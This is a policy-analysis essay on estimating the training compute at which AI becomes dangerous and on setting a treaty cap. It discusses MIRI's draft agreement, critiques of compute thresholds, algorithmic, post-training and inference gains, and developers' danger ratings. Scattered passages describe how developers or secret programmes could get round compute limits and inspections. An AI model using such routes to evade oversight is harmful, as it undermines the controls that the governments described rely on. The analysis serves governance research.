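Good test questions resemble the real one and have answers that the experts can't recall from memory. Metaculus' *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training* has resolved for two dates, at about 2.7 × 10^24 and 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP, but many specialists would know those figures. Organisers could instead ask how many models above 10^26 FLOP will exist in a few months. Epoch AI dated the first to February 2025 and projected about 30 by the start of 2027. Organisers could borrow the rules for settling the answer from the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model*. That question is about passing 10^27 FLOP, and its rules rely first on developers' statements and then on Epoch AI's estimates.

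Small versions of the onset question would be even better. For example, experts could be asked for the least training compute used by any model that was released by the end of 2025 and scored at least 50% on a given science benchmark. Organisers could work out the answers to dozens of such questions from the collection of model scores that Zhang and colleagues used, and experts would respond without looking anything up. An expert who does badly has given little reason to trust their onset estimate, though one who does well may still be wrong about compute far beyond the frontier.

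Cooke's usual three quantiles are too few for the real question, because a cautious cap depends on the bottom few per cent of the distribution. Organisers should ask experts for the 1%, 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% quantiles, starting with the extremes so that they don't anchor on the median. They should also ask for the probability that each of 10^24, 10^25, 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP would be enough to make AI dangerous. If an expert gives 10^27 as the 5% quantile but also gives 10^25 a 10% chance of being enough, the organisers can point out the conflict and ask for a revision.

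Following Erdil's example, experts should separately give the probability that no amount of training compute would be enough to make AI dangerous with 2026 algorithms. Otherwise, some would express that doubt by raising the upper quantiles of their compute estimates, and others would ignore it.

Test questions are a weak check on the 1% quantile. If an expert's stated 1% quantiles are really 5% quantiles, there is still a 36% chance that no true value falls below them in 20 test questions, compared with 82% for an expert whose quantiles are right. Lowering that 36% to 0.6% would take 100 questions, more than most busy experts would finish. The bottom of the distribution would therefore depend mainly on the reasons experts give, so organisers should collect those in writing and publish them with each person's anonymous answers, before combining the estimates.

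IDEA's private rounds would suit such a panel because its members need not meet at the same time, and the rounds could include Cooke's test questions. Some participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* wanted to find out whether language models could stand in for scarce and expensive experts. Others worried that nobody had validated this. Models could answer hundreds of test questions, so their lower quantiles would be easier to check than a person's. But their judgements reflect the data and training their developers chose, and those developers would be the companies subject to the cap.

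## The view that no estimate is good enough to rely on

The methods described so far give very different estimates at low compute, where a cautious cap would go. Extrapolating time horizons gave a probability of about one in 100,000 that 10^24 FLOP is enough to train an automated coder. The Direct Approach, with Epoch AI's inputs, gave a probability of about 5% that the same amount is enough for transformative AI, even with the less efficient algorithms of 2022. The two capabilities differ, but that hardly explains a 5,000-fold gap in probability.

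Each figure accounts for the uncertainty within one model but not for the chance that the model is wrong. When the calculated probability is tiny, that chance can matter more than the calculation. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the time-horizon model is badly wrong and that, if so, a correct model would give 5%. The total probability is then at least 0.5%, or 500 times the calculated figure. But nobody knows how to estimate the 10% or the 5% either, and there are no past cases to check them against.

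The best reason to decline to estimate is that a government choosing a cap would rely on the part of the distribution with the least evidence behind it, where the answer mostly reflects the analyst's choice of model. The government might do better to set the cap low and admit that the number is a guess. MIRI's Technical Governance Team, which wrote the draft agreement, takes roughly this position.

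### MIRI's reasons for its thresholds

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full draft. It caps training at 10^24 FLOP and requires inspectors' approval from 10^22 FLOP. It also limits post-training to 10^23 FLOP, mainly for models that exist before the agreement begins. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had released the parameters of many of them. Nobody can recall those copies, but inspectors could try to prevent large-scale retraining. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in pre-training, so the limit leaves room for ordinary fine-tuning of models trained with up to about 10^25 FLOP.

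MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains these numbers and lists four main considerations. One is the purpose of the cap, which is to let the world have the most advanced AI it can without substantially raising the risk of catastrophe. A cap that is too low would waste a huge amount of value, and one that is too high would be very dangerous.

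The next argument is that nobody knows how many FLOP it takes to train superintelligence, an automated AI researcher or any other notable dangerous capability. MIRI uses scaling laws to explain why. A forecaster has to connect a model's loss to something that matters, either through indistinguishability, as Barnett and Besiroglu did, or through benchmark scores, which may not reflect real work. Scaling laws also hold only for fixed algorithms and data quality. A company can train small models and predict how a larger one built in the same way will perform, but a cap has to hold against developers whose methods keep improving. MIRI thinks solid predictions might become possible if a halt really stopped progress on algorithms and data, but governments would have to choose a number for the cap before then.

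This objection is weaker against an estimate for the day the agreement begins. Under MIRI's draft, monitored runs could use only techniques on an approved list, so a forecaster would mainly need to predict the one or two years of progress before the agreement starts. Even that is difficult. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls several-fold each year, and possibly tenfold or more. In MIRI's analysis of catch-up progress, Aaron Scher's own forecast was a 20-fold fall over the next year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200, so one year of progress adds two orders of magnitude to the range.

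MIRI's third consideration is that frontier models may already be close to some dangerous capabilities. Tests can't determine whether they are, because results are often a poor guide to how models perform in real use, and evaluators may not find everything a model can do. When MIRI wrote this, it had only anecdotal evidence that AI was speeding up research inside AI companies. METR's later estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast, largely because of AI, makes the point more persuasive.

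The last consideration is caution. MIRI thinks governments should treat AI training the way a driver in fog should treat a road with a cliff somewhere ahead, by braking. Scher (2025) used the same image in an August talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, saying "we also don't know where the line is".

MIRI is open about how uncertain the numbers are. In the talk, Scher put the limit on unmonitored clusters at eight H100 chips, and by November it was 16. Scher and colleagues ask readers to treat the draft's numbers as guesses that need further study. MIRI also admits that the agreement gambles on more than the cap. Nobody would inspect runs below 10^22 FLOP, so the agreement also depends on illicit research not finding a way to build dangerous AI with that little compute. Large secret clusters could defeat both limits.

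Practical concerns had less influence. A run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is much easier to notice than one of 10^24 on 1,000 chips. This favours a higher cap, but MIRI gave it little weight. MIRI did set the monitoring threshold at 10^22 FLOP, high enough that hobbyists wouldn't cross it by accident, since reaching it takes 16 H100s about a week.

### Hooker's objection to compute thresholds

MIRI believes compute tracks capability well enough to be worth limiting, although nobody knows the right limit. Sara Hooker, who led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, doubts that a fixed limit can stay right for long. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) criticises the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP and the 10^26 FLOP threshold in a 2023 US executive order, neither of which prohibited anything. Hooker argues that the relationship between compute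 and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly to support such thresholds, and that no government has justified choosing these numbers over others.

Much of the evidence comes from small models. On a public ranking of open models, the best score among those with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Llama-3 8B easily outperforms Falcon 180B, which has more than 22 times as many parameters. But training compute also depends on the amount of training text. By the six-operations rule, Llama-3 8B would take as much compute as Falcon 180B if trained on 22.5 times as much text. Any remaining gain comes from better data and algorithms, which lower the onset over time, but compute and capability remain linked at a given date. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, from the AI news site Transformer, answers that the frontier language models have consistently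 been those trained with the most compute.

A cap has to account for how capable the best small models can be, and the existence of some weak large models doesn't change that. Hooker's evidence about small models supports a lower cap at least as well as it supports having none.

Hooker is more convincing on the gap between compute and risk. Two models trained with the same amount of compute can pose very different risks if only one has had safety training. The US order also set a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences. One such model, xTrimoPGLM, used six times that much compute but didn't seem much riskier than its predecessors. A developer could also avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological data below half of the total. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a shorter version of the argument for policymakers, warns that developers may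 game thresholds instead of reducing risk. Cohere develops models, so it has a commercial interest in how governments regulate them.

Hooker also argues that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale. Loss is fairly predictable, but performance on many tasks improves erratically. Coding performance, however, has improved fairly predictably across ten orders of magnitude of compute, so the objection is weaker there.

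Hooker would replace fixed thresholds with a moving one that picks out the top 5% to 10% of each year's models on an index of several measures. This is a sensible way to choose which models to audit, but it can't serve as a cap. Some models will always be in the top 10%, whether that year's models are all harmless or all dangerous. And if the index includes test results, nobody can calculate a model's score before training it.

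*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) objects to caps more directly, arguing that compute is such an imperfect proxy that it should not determine when a risky activity may go ahead. MIRI's draft partly meets this objection by letting inspectors refuse or pause any run above 10^22 FLOP, even one well below the cap.

Most defenders of compute thresholds favor something milder than a ban. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) treats them as one tool among many, to be combined with capability tests. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that compute and cost may be the only workable proxies until government agencies can evaluate AI well. It sees little downside in using these proxies to decide which developers must register their models, but wants careful cost-benefit analysis before governments restrict deployment. *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*,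 a post in the Hyperdimensional newsletter, accepts thresholds as a way to get large developers talking to the government, but expects them to be ineffective for rules that impose real costs. The experts in the OECD survey were also more supportive of using compute to select systems for scrutiny than to judge risk. A ban therefore has much less support than a reporting rule, though those who reject compute still have to name something else that inspectors can measure before training.

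### What a cap assumes about the onset

A government can't choose a cap without assuming something about how likely AI is to be dangerous at different levels of training compute, even if it publishes no estimate. Allowing runs of up to 10^24 FLOP is defensible only if danger below that level is unlikely enough to accept. The fog analogy depends on the same kind of assumption, because MIRI's draft slows the car without stopping it, and choosing 10^24 over 10^22 requires some idea of where the cliff is. Scher and colleagues state their assumption when they describe 10^24 FLOP as "below the level at which we expect AIs to be dangerous" with current algorithms, which means they think the dangerous level is probably above 10^24.

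In the illustrative distribution, the probability that the onset is at or below 10^24 FLOP is about 0.6%. But a cap fixes only one point on the curve, so many other distributions are compatible with it. Suppose a government accepts a probability of at most 1% and thinks the onset is normally distributed in log10 FLOP. To defend a cap of 10^24 FLOP, it must believe that the median exponent is at least 24 plus 2.33 standard deviations. The median must then be at least 10^28.7 FLOP if the standard deviation is 2 orders of magnitude, and at least 10^33.3 FLOP if it is 4.

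The less a government claims to know, the harder it is to defend a given cap. If every exponent from 20 to 40 were equally likely, there would be a 20% chance that 10^24 FLOP is enough to make an AI dangerous, which few people would accept. MIRI can defend its cap only because it knows something, mainly that models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP have not so far been dangerous in MIRI's sense.

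The implied probability also changes before the agreement begins. The table shows how the illustrative 0.6% changes after two years at different rates of algorithmic progress, including both ends of Scher's interval.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Median onset after two years | Probability that 10^24 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 10^28.4 FLOP | 1.4% |
| 3 times | 10^28.0 FLOP | 2.2% |
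| 20 times | 10^26.4 FLOP | 12% |
| 200 times | 10^24.4 FLOP | 42% |

The lower rows are probably too pessimistic. Scher was forecasting how quickly developers catch up with existing models, which they do partly by training on those models' outputs. Developers can't do that for a capability no model has. The data are also noisy, and estimates for single levels of capability range from about 2 to 30,000 times a year. But a cap that looks cautious when diplomats draft it could be quite risky by the time it takes effect.

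Sceptics can answer that publishing a probability would make matters worse. Officials might remember the 0.6% and forget that it came from an arbitrary curve. Hooker gives the thresholds in the US order as an example of how easily unsupported numbers spread. The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian said they had huge "signaling power", and Hooker thinks they probably influenced the European debate. A probability also gives negotiators more to bargain over than an admission that nobody knows. In the illustrative distribution, a delegation that persuades the others to accept 5% instead of 0.6% raises the cap from 10^24 to about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. It could get a similar result by bringing experts who favour a higher median.

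The worry about bargaining is reasonable but untested, since no governments have negotiated a compute cap. However, the FLOP figure in Hooker's example spread without a distribution attached, and an agreement has to state such a figure anyway. A government that gives no reason for choosing 10^24 FLOP would also struggle to argue against 10^25.

Revising the cap later also requires an estimate. The draft lets its technical body propose new thresholds after testing models, and in an emergency the body's head can make immediate changes that last thirty days. If a model trained with 10^23 FLOP proved surprisingly capable, the body would need at least a rough idea of how much compute makes a model dangerous to decide whether to halve the cap or cut it a hundredfold. The sceptics' case is strongest against precise figures, and governments could answer much of it by publishing a wide range of probabilities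 and explaining the reasons for each end.

### Too low or too high

One reader of MIRI's explanation on the forum LessWrong pointed out that the 10^24 FLOP figure is far below the European and Californian thresholds, so policymakers may dismiss it as extreme. The reader hoped the proposal would succeed, and suspected that politics had shaped the existing thresholds more than safety analysis had. MIRI agreed, and replied that it had concentrated on the safety analysis. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls a threshold of 10^24 FLOP the most cautious option but warns of unnecessary regulatory burdens.

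A ban would be much more burdensome than a reporting rule. MIRI's draft reduces the burden by letting people keep using existing models and allowing exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues also point out that earlier treaties set limits below what countries already had. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, made the major naval powers scrap dozens of large warships. But those governments knew what a battleship could do, whereas this cap would make developers give up larger models whose danger is uncertain.

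Another reader thought 10^24 might be far too high, because superintelligence could be possible with 10^20 FLOP, or about 27 hours on a single H100. Some commenters on AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040, made a similar argument about limits on large data centres. They expect researchers to find an algorithm efficient enough to run on modest hardware. Others replied that most algorithmic progress depends on a lot of compute, and that the plan includes measures to slow that progress.

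If AI really becomes dangerous near 10^20 FLOP of training compute, lowering the cap would not help much. The 16 H100s that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored could reach that total in under two hours. The reader who suggested the figure concluded that enforcing such a limit would be impractical and that governments need a plan that doesn't depend on it. MIRI's draft relies on restricting research to stop algorithms from becoming that efficient, but Scher and colleagues concede that the draft would not hold up if a different approach to AI succeeded with far less compute.

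## Whether training compute alone fixes the danger

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a small open model released in 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020. Epoch AI points out that gpt-oss-20b scores far higher than GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. A cap on training FLOP would either allow both models or forbid both.

Gaps like this also occur between models of the same period. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. Even after they allowed for compute, release date and developer, models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. If the spread is symmetrical on a log scale, a model at the 90th percentile is about six times as efficient as a typical one. An onset estimated from typical models would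 then be about 0.8 orders of magnitude (OOM) too high for a cap, because a cap also has to work for unusually efficient models.

Compute still explained 80% to 90% of the performance of the top models, because their training runs had grown about 5,000-fold. Training compute is therefore a good indicator of who leads the field, but it is much less useful for estimating the most capable model anyone could train with 10^24 FLOP.

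### Better algorithms and data

The usual starting point is that training methods become about three times as efficient each year. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) fitted a scaling law to 231 models from 2012 to 2023, using a formula in which each parameter and each token counts for more in later years. They estimated that the compute needed to predict text equally well halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. The formula falsely assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, and Epoch AI reports an argument by Parker Whitfill that the true growth in efficiency could be as much as nine times slower.

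Several other estimates are near three, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists one based on predicting text, one based on the price of running open models, and a guess by Anthropic's chief executive.

Recent estimates based on benchmarks are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many tests into one capability scale and finds that the compute needed for a given score falls sixfold a year. This estimate depends on how much extra compute improves a model when the algorithms stay the same, which the paper measures in three families of Llama models. The estimated yearly fall ranges from none to 50-fold, depending on the family.

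MIRI's estimate of 16 to 60 times applies to catching up with existing models. A critic in the discussion of MIRI's post objected that newer models are more likely to be tuned to the benchmarks, and that many reason at length before answering, which moves some of the compute from training to inference. But the same critic predicted that the compute needed to match one DeepSeek model would fall about 13-fold in a year.

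Experiments give much lower rates. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small networks with old and new designs. Most innovations saved less than half the compute. The Transformer, the design behind current language models, saved far more, and its advantage over the older LSTM design grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolated to 2023 levels of compute, the switch to an early form of Transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. This switch and a better balance between parameters and data together account for 88% of the total gain on a log scale.

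On this account, algorithms appeared to improve steadily mainly because developers kept scaling up a few good ideas. Gundlach and colleagues infer that limits on compute, including legal ones, could substantially slow algorithmic progress. Slower progress would help a cap stay effective for longer. But they extrapolated the LSTM results by about five orders of magnitude and did not run experiments on post-training or data.

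Better data may matter more than better training recipes. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, paired every year's public training recipe with every year's public dataset, using up to 10^19 FLOP per run. Between 2019 and 2025, better data was worth a factor of 12 and better recipes a factor of 3.7. The newest recipe and data together improved on the oldest pair by a factor of 1.57 per year. They suspect that careful filtering helps small models most, because small models have little capacity to waste on poor text.

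| Source | What it measures | Yearly fall in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Public recipes and data, up to 10^19 FLOP | 1.57 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Selected innovations, at the compute of each year's notable models | 2.1 times |
| Ho and colleagues | Predicting text, 2012–2023 | 2.8 times |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Combined benchmark scores | 6 times (range 1 to 50) |
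| Epoch AI | One researcher's best guess, including post-training | 10 times (80% interval 2 to 50) |
| MIRI | Catching up with existing models, including post-training | 16 to 60 times |

The disagreement about scale affects the shape of the onset distribution as well as its position. If new methods save more compute in larger runs, high onsets fall further than low ones and the distribution narrows. If better data helps small runs most, the lower tail falls furthest, which is worse for a cap. A cap might also encourage research that improves small runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that under a long-term limit on compute, developers might find algorithms that make ever better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

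### Post-training

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) compares post-training methods by expressing each improvement as a compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a model trained with C FLOP reaches a certain score once it has learned to use a calculator, and a model without the calculator would need C′ FLOP to reach the same score. The gain is C′/C. A gain of 5 means that learning to use the calculator improved the score on that test as much as using five times the training compute would have.

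"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" reviewed ways to improve models after their initial training. Most improved performance as much as using over 5 times the training compute would have, and some as much as using over 20 times. Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that could use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and arithmetic, even though GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. Teaching Toolformer to use the tools took about 0.1% as much compute as its original training.

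These gains are often narrow. Training a model on examples of people following instructions improved its ability to follow instructions as much as a more than 3,900-fold increase in training compute would, but gave no gain on many other language tests. Davidson and colleagues relied on published results and could often calculate only a lower bound. They also did not establish how far the gains from different methods combine. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the separate gains from several improvements multiplied to a factor of 21.7, but the improvements used together gave a factor of only 7.9, so multiplying gains can overstate the total.

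Reinforcement learning has since become a large part of training, and its gains are broader. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that early reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, improved on science and mathematics tests about as much as they would have with ten times the pre-training compute. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science*, OpenAI used one base model, GPT-4o, for its o1, o3 and GPT-5 series, so 18 months of progress came from post-training alone. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* finds that the best models improved almost twice as fast after April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared.

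GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 with less training compute. On the capability scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5, set to reason at length, scores 2.65. If capability rises by 0.168 each time compute grows by a factor of e, a rough estimate is that matching GPT-5 by scale alone would have taken e^(0.56/0.168), or about 28 times GPT-4.5's compute. Using the slopes for individual Llama families instead gives estimates from 16 to more than 100 times. The gap reflects better algorithms and longer reasoning as well as post-training.

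Nobody outside the companies can turn such comparisons into a reliable yearly rate, because too little is public about the compute spent on post-training. Epoch AI found one estimate of the rate, a factor of three per year, which Anthropic gave informally and without explanation.

### Inference compute

A developer can also improve results by spending more computation when the model runs. The model can reason for longer, or attempt a problem a hundred times and submit the best answer. The figures collected by Davidson and colleagues imply a rough exchange rate:

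| Method | Increase in inference compute | Equivalent increase in training compute | Training OOM per inference OOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning step by step | 10 times | more than 9 times | about 1 |
| Choosing the best of 100 answers | 200 times | more than 26 times | about 0.6 |
| Running the model as an agent | about 80 times | more than 10 times | about 0.5 |

On these tasks, each tenfold increase in inference compute replaced at least a threefold increase in training compute. This substitution works best when a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and coding. It should work less well for designing a pathogen, because nobody can easily find out which of a hundred protocols works.

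For a single task, this extra inference takes very little compute compared with training. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP on 20 tokens per parameter has about 90 billion parameters, and producing a token takes two operations per parameter. A thousand attempts of 10,000 tokens each would take about 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP, or less than two millionths of the training compute. The 16 H100 chips that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored could do this in two minutes at the speed MIRI assumes for training, although chips usually run less efficiently when generating text. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also finds that the price of the inference needed to reach a given benchmark score has fallen five- to tenfold a year.

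The effect on a cap depends on when developers use the inference. If they use it after release, a model that inspectors approved at 10^24 FLOP could perform like one trained with ten times as much. If they use it during training, the model generates many attempts and learns from the best ones, so it keeps the improvement even when it runs with little compute. Inspectors can at least count that training computation before the model leaves the data centre.

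Defining an onset therefore requires a stated inference budget as well as a capability and a date. Someone seeking help with one weapon might spend thousands of times the usual amount on a few questions, while a company replacing its researchers would need to be able to afford to run the model all year.

### Moving an onset of 10^28 FLOP

Suppose an analyst estimates that a plain pre-trained model using today's algorithms becomes dangerous at 10^28 FLOP of training compute, with a standard deviation of 2 orders of magnitude. The cap takes effect in two years, when people will be able to use better algorithms, apply post-training, and run the finished model with 100 times the usual inference compute. The figures below are assumptions, but the estimates above make them plausible.

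| Change | Equivalent gain in training compute | Standard deviation | Median onset afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years of better pre-training, at 3.2 times a year | 10 times | 0.6 OOM | 10^27 FLOP |
| Post-training | 10 times | 0.5 OOM | 10^26 FLOP |
| 100 times the usual inference | 10 times | 0.5 OOM | 10^25 FLOP |

If the errors are independent, their variances add:

2² + 0.6² + 0.5² + 0.5² = 4.86

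The new standard deviation is the square root of this, or 2.2 OOM. The probability that the onset is at or below 10^24 FLOP rises from 2.3% to 32.5%. Nearly all of the increase comes from moving the median, since moving it and leaving the standard deviation at 2 OOM would give 31%.

The extra width matters much more to an analyst who starts with a narrow distribution. If the initial standard deviation is 0.5 OOM, moving the median alone gives a probability of 2.3%, and adding the three variances raises it to 17%. An analyst who is confident about plain models can't stay confident once the estimate has to cover future algorithms, post-training and inference.

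The three gains are uncertain for different reasons. The gain from pre-training is a forecast, and an error in the yearly rate doubles over two years. Much of the post-training gain has already happened, so developers could measure it. The gain from inference depends largely on how much users choose to spend.

The errors are probably also correlated. If AI speeds up research, pre-training and post-training should both improve faster than expected. With a correlation of 0.5 between each pair of errors, the probability in the narrow case rises from 17% to 24%. The correlation can also be negative, because attributing more of a fixed amount of observed progress to post-training leaves less for pre-training.

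An analyst can also easily count the same gain twice. Epoch AI's guess of a tenfold gain per year already includes post-training, so an analyst who uses it for the first row should leave new post-training methods out of the second. The tenfold gain from early reasoning models includes the effect of longer reasoning, which is perhaps half the benefit, so the third row should cover only inference beyond what such models normally use.

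### Whether reinforcement learning and synthetic data count

A developer could easily get around a cap on pre-training alone by stopping at the limit and using the rest of its compute for reinforcement learning. A rule that covers reinforcement learning must also specify which operations count. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and learning from it takes about six. If a developer generates ten attempts and trains on only one, generating the attempts takes 20 operations for every 6 used for learning. A rule that counted only the learning would miss 77% of the computation.

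Synthetic data raises the same problem. Generating a trillion tokens with a model of 200 billion parameters takes 4 × 10^23 FLOP, or 40% of MIRI's proposed cap. Counting that compute toward the cap seems reasonable, but it still leaves out the compute used to train the larger model that generated the data. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. Developers can only copy capabilities that some model already has, so this omission matters more for help with weapons than for superintelligence.

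MIRI's separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training closes part of the gap, although MIRI concedes that the rules for counting FLOP need more work. The limit is still generous for the largest existing models. It is only about 0.01% of GPT-6 Astra's training compute, but WebGPT, which learned to answer questions with a web browser, needed about the same share for a gain of more than 13 times. Developers have surely used the known methods on Astra already, so the danger would come from new methods.

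### Holding the other factors still

Defenders of a cap can answer that no one proposes to limit training compute alone. MIRI's draft also restricts research on algorithms, which should make compute a more reliable guide to capability. Without such restrictions, the cap would have to fall as fast as algorithms improve. If algorithms became 3 times as efficient each year, the cap would have to fall from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP, where MIRI's monitoring begins, in just over four years. At 10 times a year it would have to fall that far in two years, and at 60 times in 13 months.

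In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett of MIRI (not the Barnett of the Direct Approach) examines how such a regime could fail. He thinks governments would need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months, and he classes algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse.

Limits on research are easier to enforce because few people can advance the frontier. Inspectors could interview them regularly, and a government would find it hard to recruit many of them in secret. But researchers could move to countries that refuse inspection, and governments may not open classified programmes to inspectors. Limits aimed at people would also be much less effective once AI can do the research.

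The last problem could arise even if nobody trained a larger model. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models AI research with a fixed stock of chips and human researchers. Progress accelerates without limit in 49% of the simulations, though Tadepalli warns against treating that figure as a probability. The model also leaves out the possibility that better algorithms need larger training runs, the case in which a cap would help most. The result depends mainly on how fast AI becomes more efficient, and estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten.

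Inference could come under a joint limit. For example, a rule might require that

log10(training FLOP) + 0.5 × log10(inference multiple) ≤ 24

where the inference multiple compares the computation spent on a task with the usual amount. A model trained with 10^23 FLOP could then use 100 times the usual inference, and one trained with 10^24 could use no more than usual. Nobody appears to have proposed such a rule in detail, and it would be hard to enforce. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, concentrate on pre-training, while noting that agreements may later have to cover post-training or inference. One of their more promising ideas is to slow the connections between groups of chips, so that the chips can generate text but can't join a large training run. That would do nothing to limit inference.

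A joint limit also fails once a model leaves the monitored data centres. Barnett notes that a model trained on 10,000 or more chips can run on a few, and that nobody can verify the deletion of every copy. Governments could instead allow for extra inference in advance by setting a lower training cap. If they think someone might use 1,000 times the usual inference (three orders of magnitude more), and each order of magnitude of extra inference replaces between half and one order of magnitude of training, the cap should be 1.5 to 3 orders of magnitude lower than for ordinary use.

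## What models already trained reveal about the onset

Most estimates so far place the onset above the training compute of any existing model. But the developers of several models have judged that those models already have a dangerous capability, or have been unable to rule it out. If one of these models does have such a capability, the onset of that capability is no higher than the model's training compute.

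### Capabilities that developers have reported

The large AI companies publish safety policies that list dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each one requires. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical. In biology, a model is High if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat, and Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a goal.

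In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with safeguards against theft of the model and against its use for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 needed these safeguards, but had concluded that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not. Two months later OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code, as having High capability in biology. It was the first OpenAI product with that rating, according to Fortune (2025). The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) calls this a precaution and says OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

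The cybersecurity judgements of 2026 have firmer support. OpenAI first rated a model High in February. On 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. By 1 September it had decided that Astra was at that level. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model found previously unknown flaws in a specially protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

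Self-improvement, the category that covers speeding up AI research, was the last to reach OpenAI's High rating. In September OpenAI still rated Astra below High in this category. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that in November GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model OpenAI released to the public with a High rating for self-improvement.

| Date | Model | Developer's judgement | Training FLOP |
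|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Dangerous help with weapons not ruled out | 10^25 to 5 × 10^26 |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | High in biology, as a precaution | 10^25 to 5 × 10^26 |
| February 2026 | OpenAI's first model rated High in cybersecurity | High in cybersecurity | 10^25 to 10^27 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | High in cybersecurity and biology | 10^25 to 10^27 |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Could help make a known biological or chemical weapon, but not a new one | Unknown |
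| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology | Nearly 10^27 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and AI self-improvement | Unknown, probably more than GPT-6 Astra |

Laboratories seldom publish training compute. Only the figure for GPT-6 Astra is an ordinary estimate, and the ranges for the other models are much cruder. The lower end assumes that training a leading model takes at least 10^25 FLOP, a level 33 models had reached by mid-2025. The upper end for 2025 models is the compute used to train Grok 4, the largest known run of that year. For OpenAI's 2026 models before Astra, the upper end is Astra's compute, because OpenAI called Astra's run its largest ever.

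Even the estimate for Astra is rough, because Axios reported neither the type of chip nor the length of the run. If the chips' useful speed and the training time could each be half or double the values behind an estimate of 10^27 FLOP, the true total could be anywhere from 2.5 × 10^26 to 4 × 10^27 FLOP. OpenAI also used other models to supervise Astra's training, and an outside estimate may not count their computation. The total for GPT-6.2 Astra is further uncertain because in late August OpenAI restarted a large reinforcement learning run that it had paused.

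### How much the ratings prove

A rating is a company's decision about safeguards, and the evidence behind it can be indirect. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) bases Astra's High rating in biology mainly on four written tests of laboratory knowledge. Astra answered 56% of virology questions correctly, while 36 virologists had averaged 22%. But it scored only 41% on correcting errors planted in published protocols, below the 54% that OpenAI uses as its standard for a strong expert. Astra passed three of the four tests, one of them only because OpenAI counted refusals to answer as successes. OpenAI says that trials in real laboratories might still change its conclusion.

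The tests can also miss abilities. OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound because better prompting, fine-tuning or longer attempts might reveal more.

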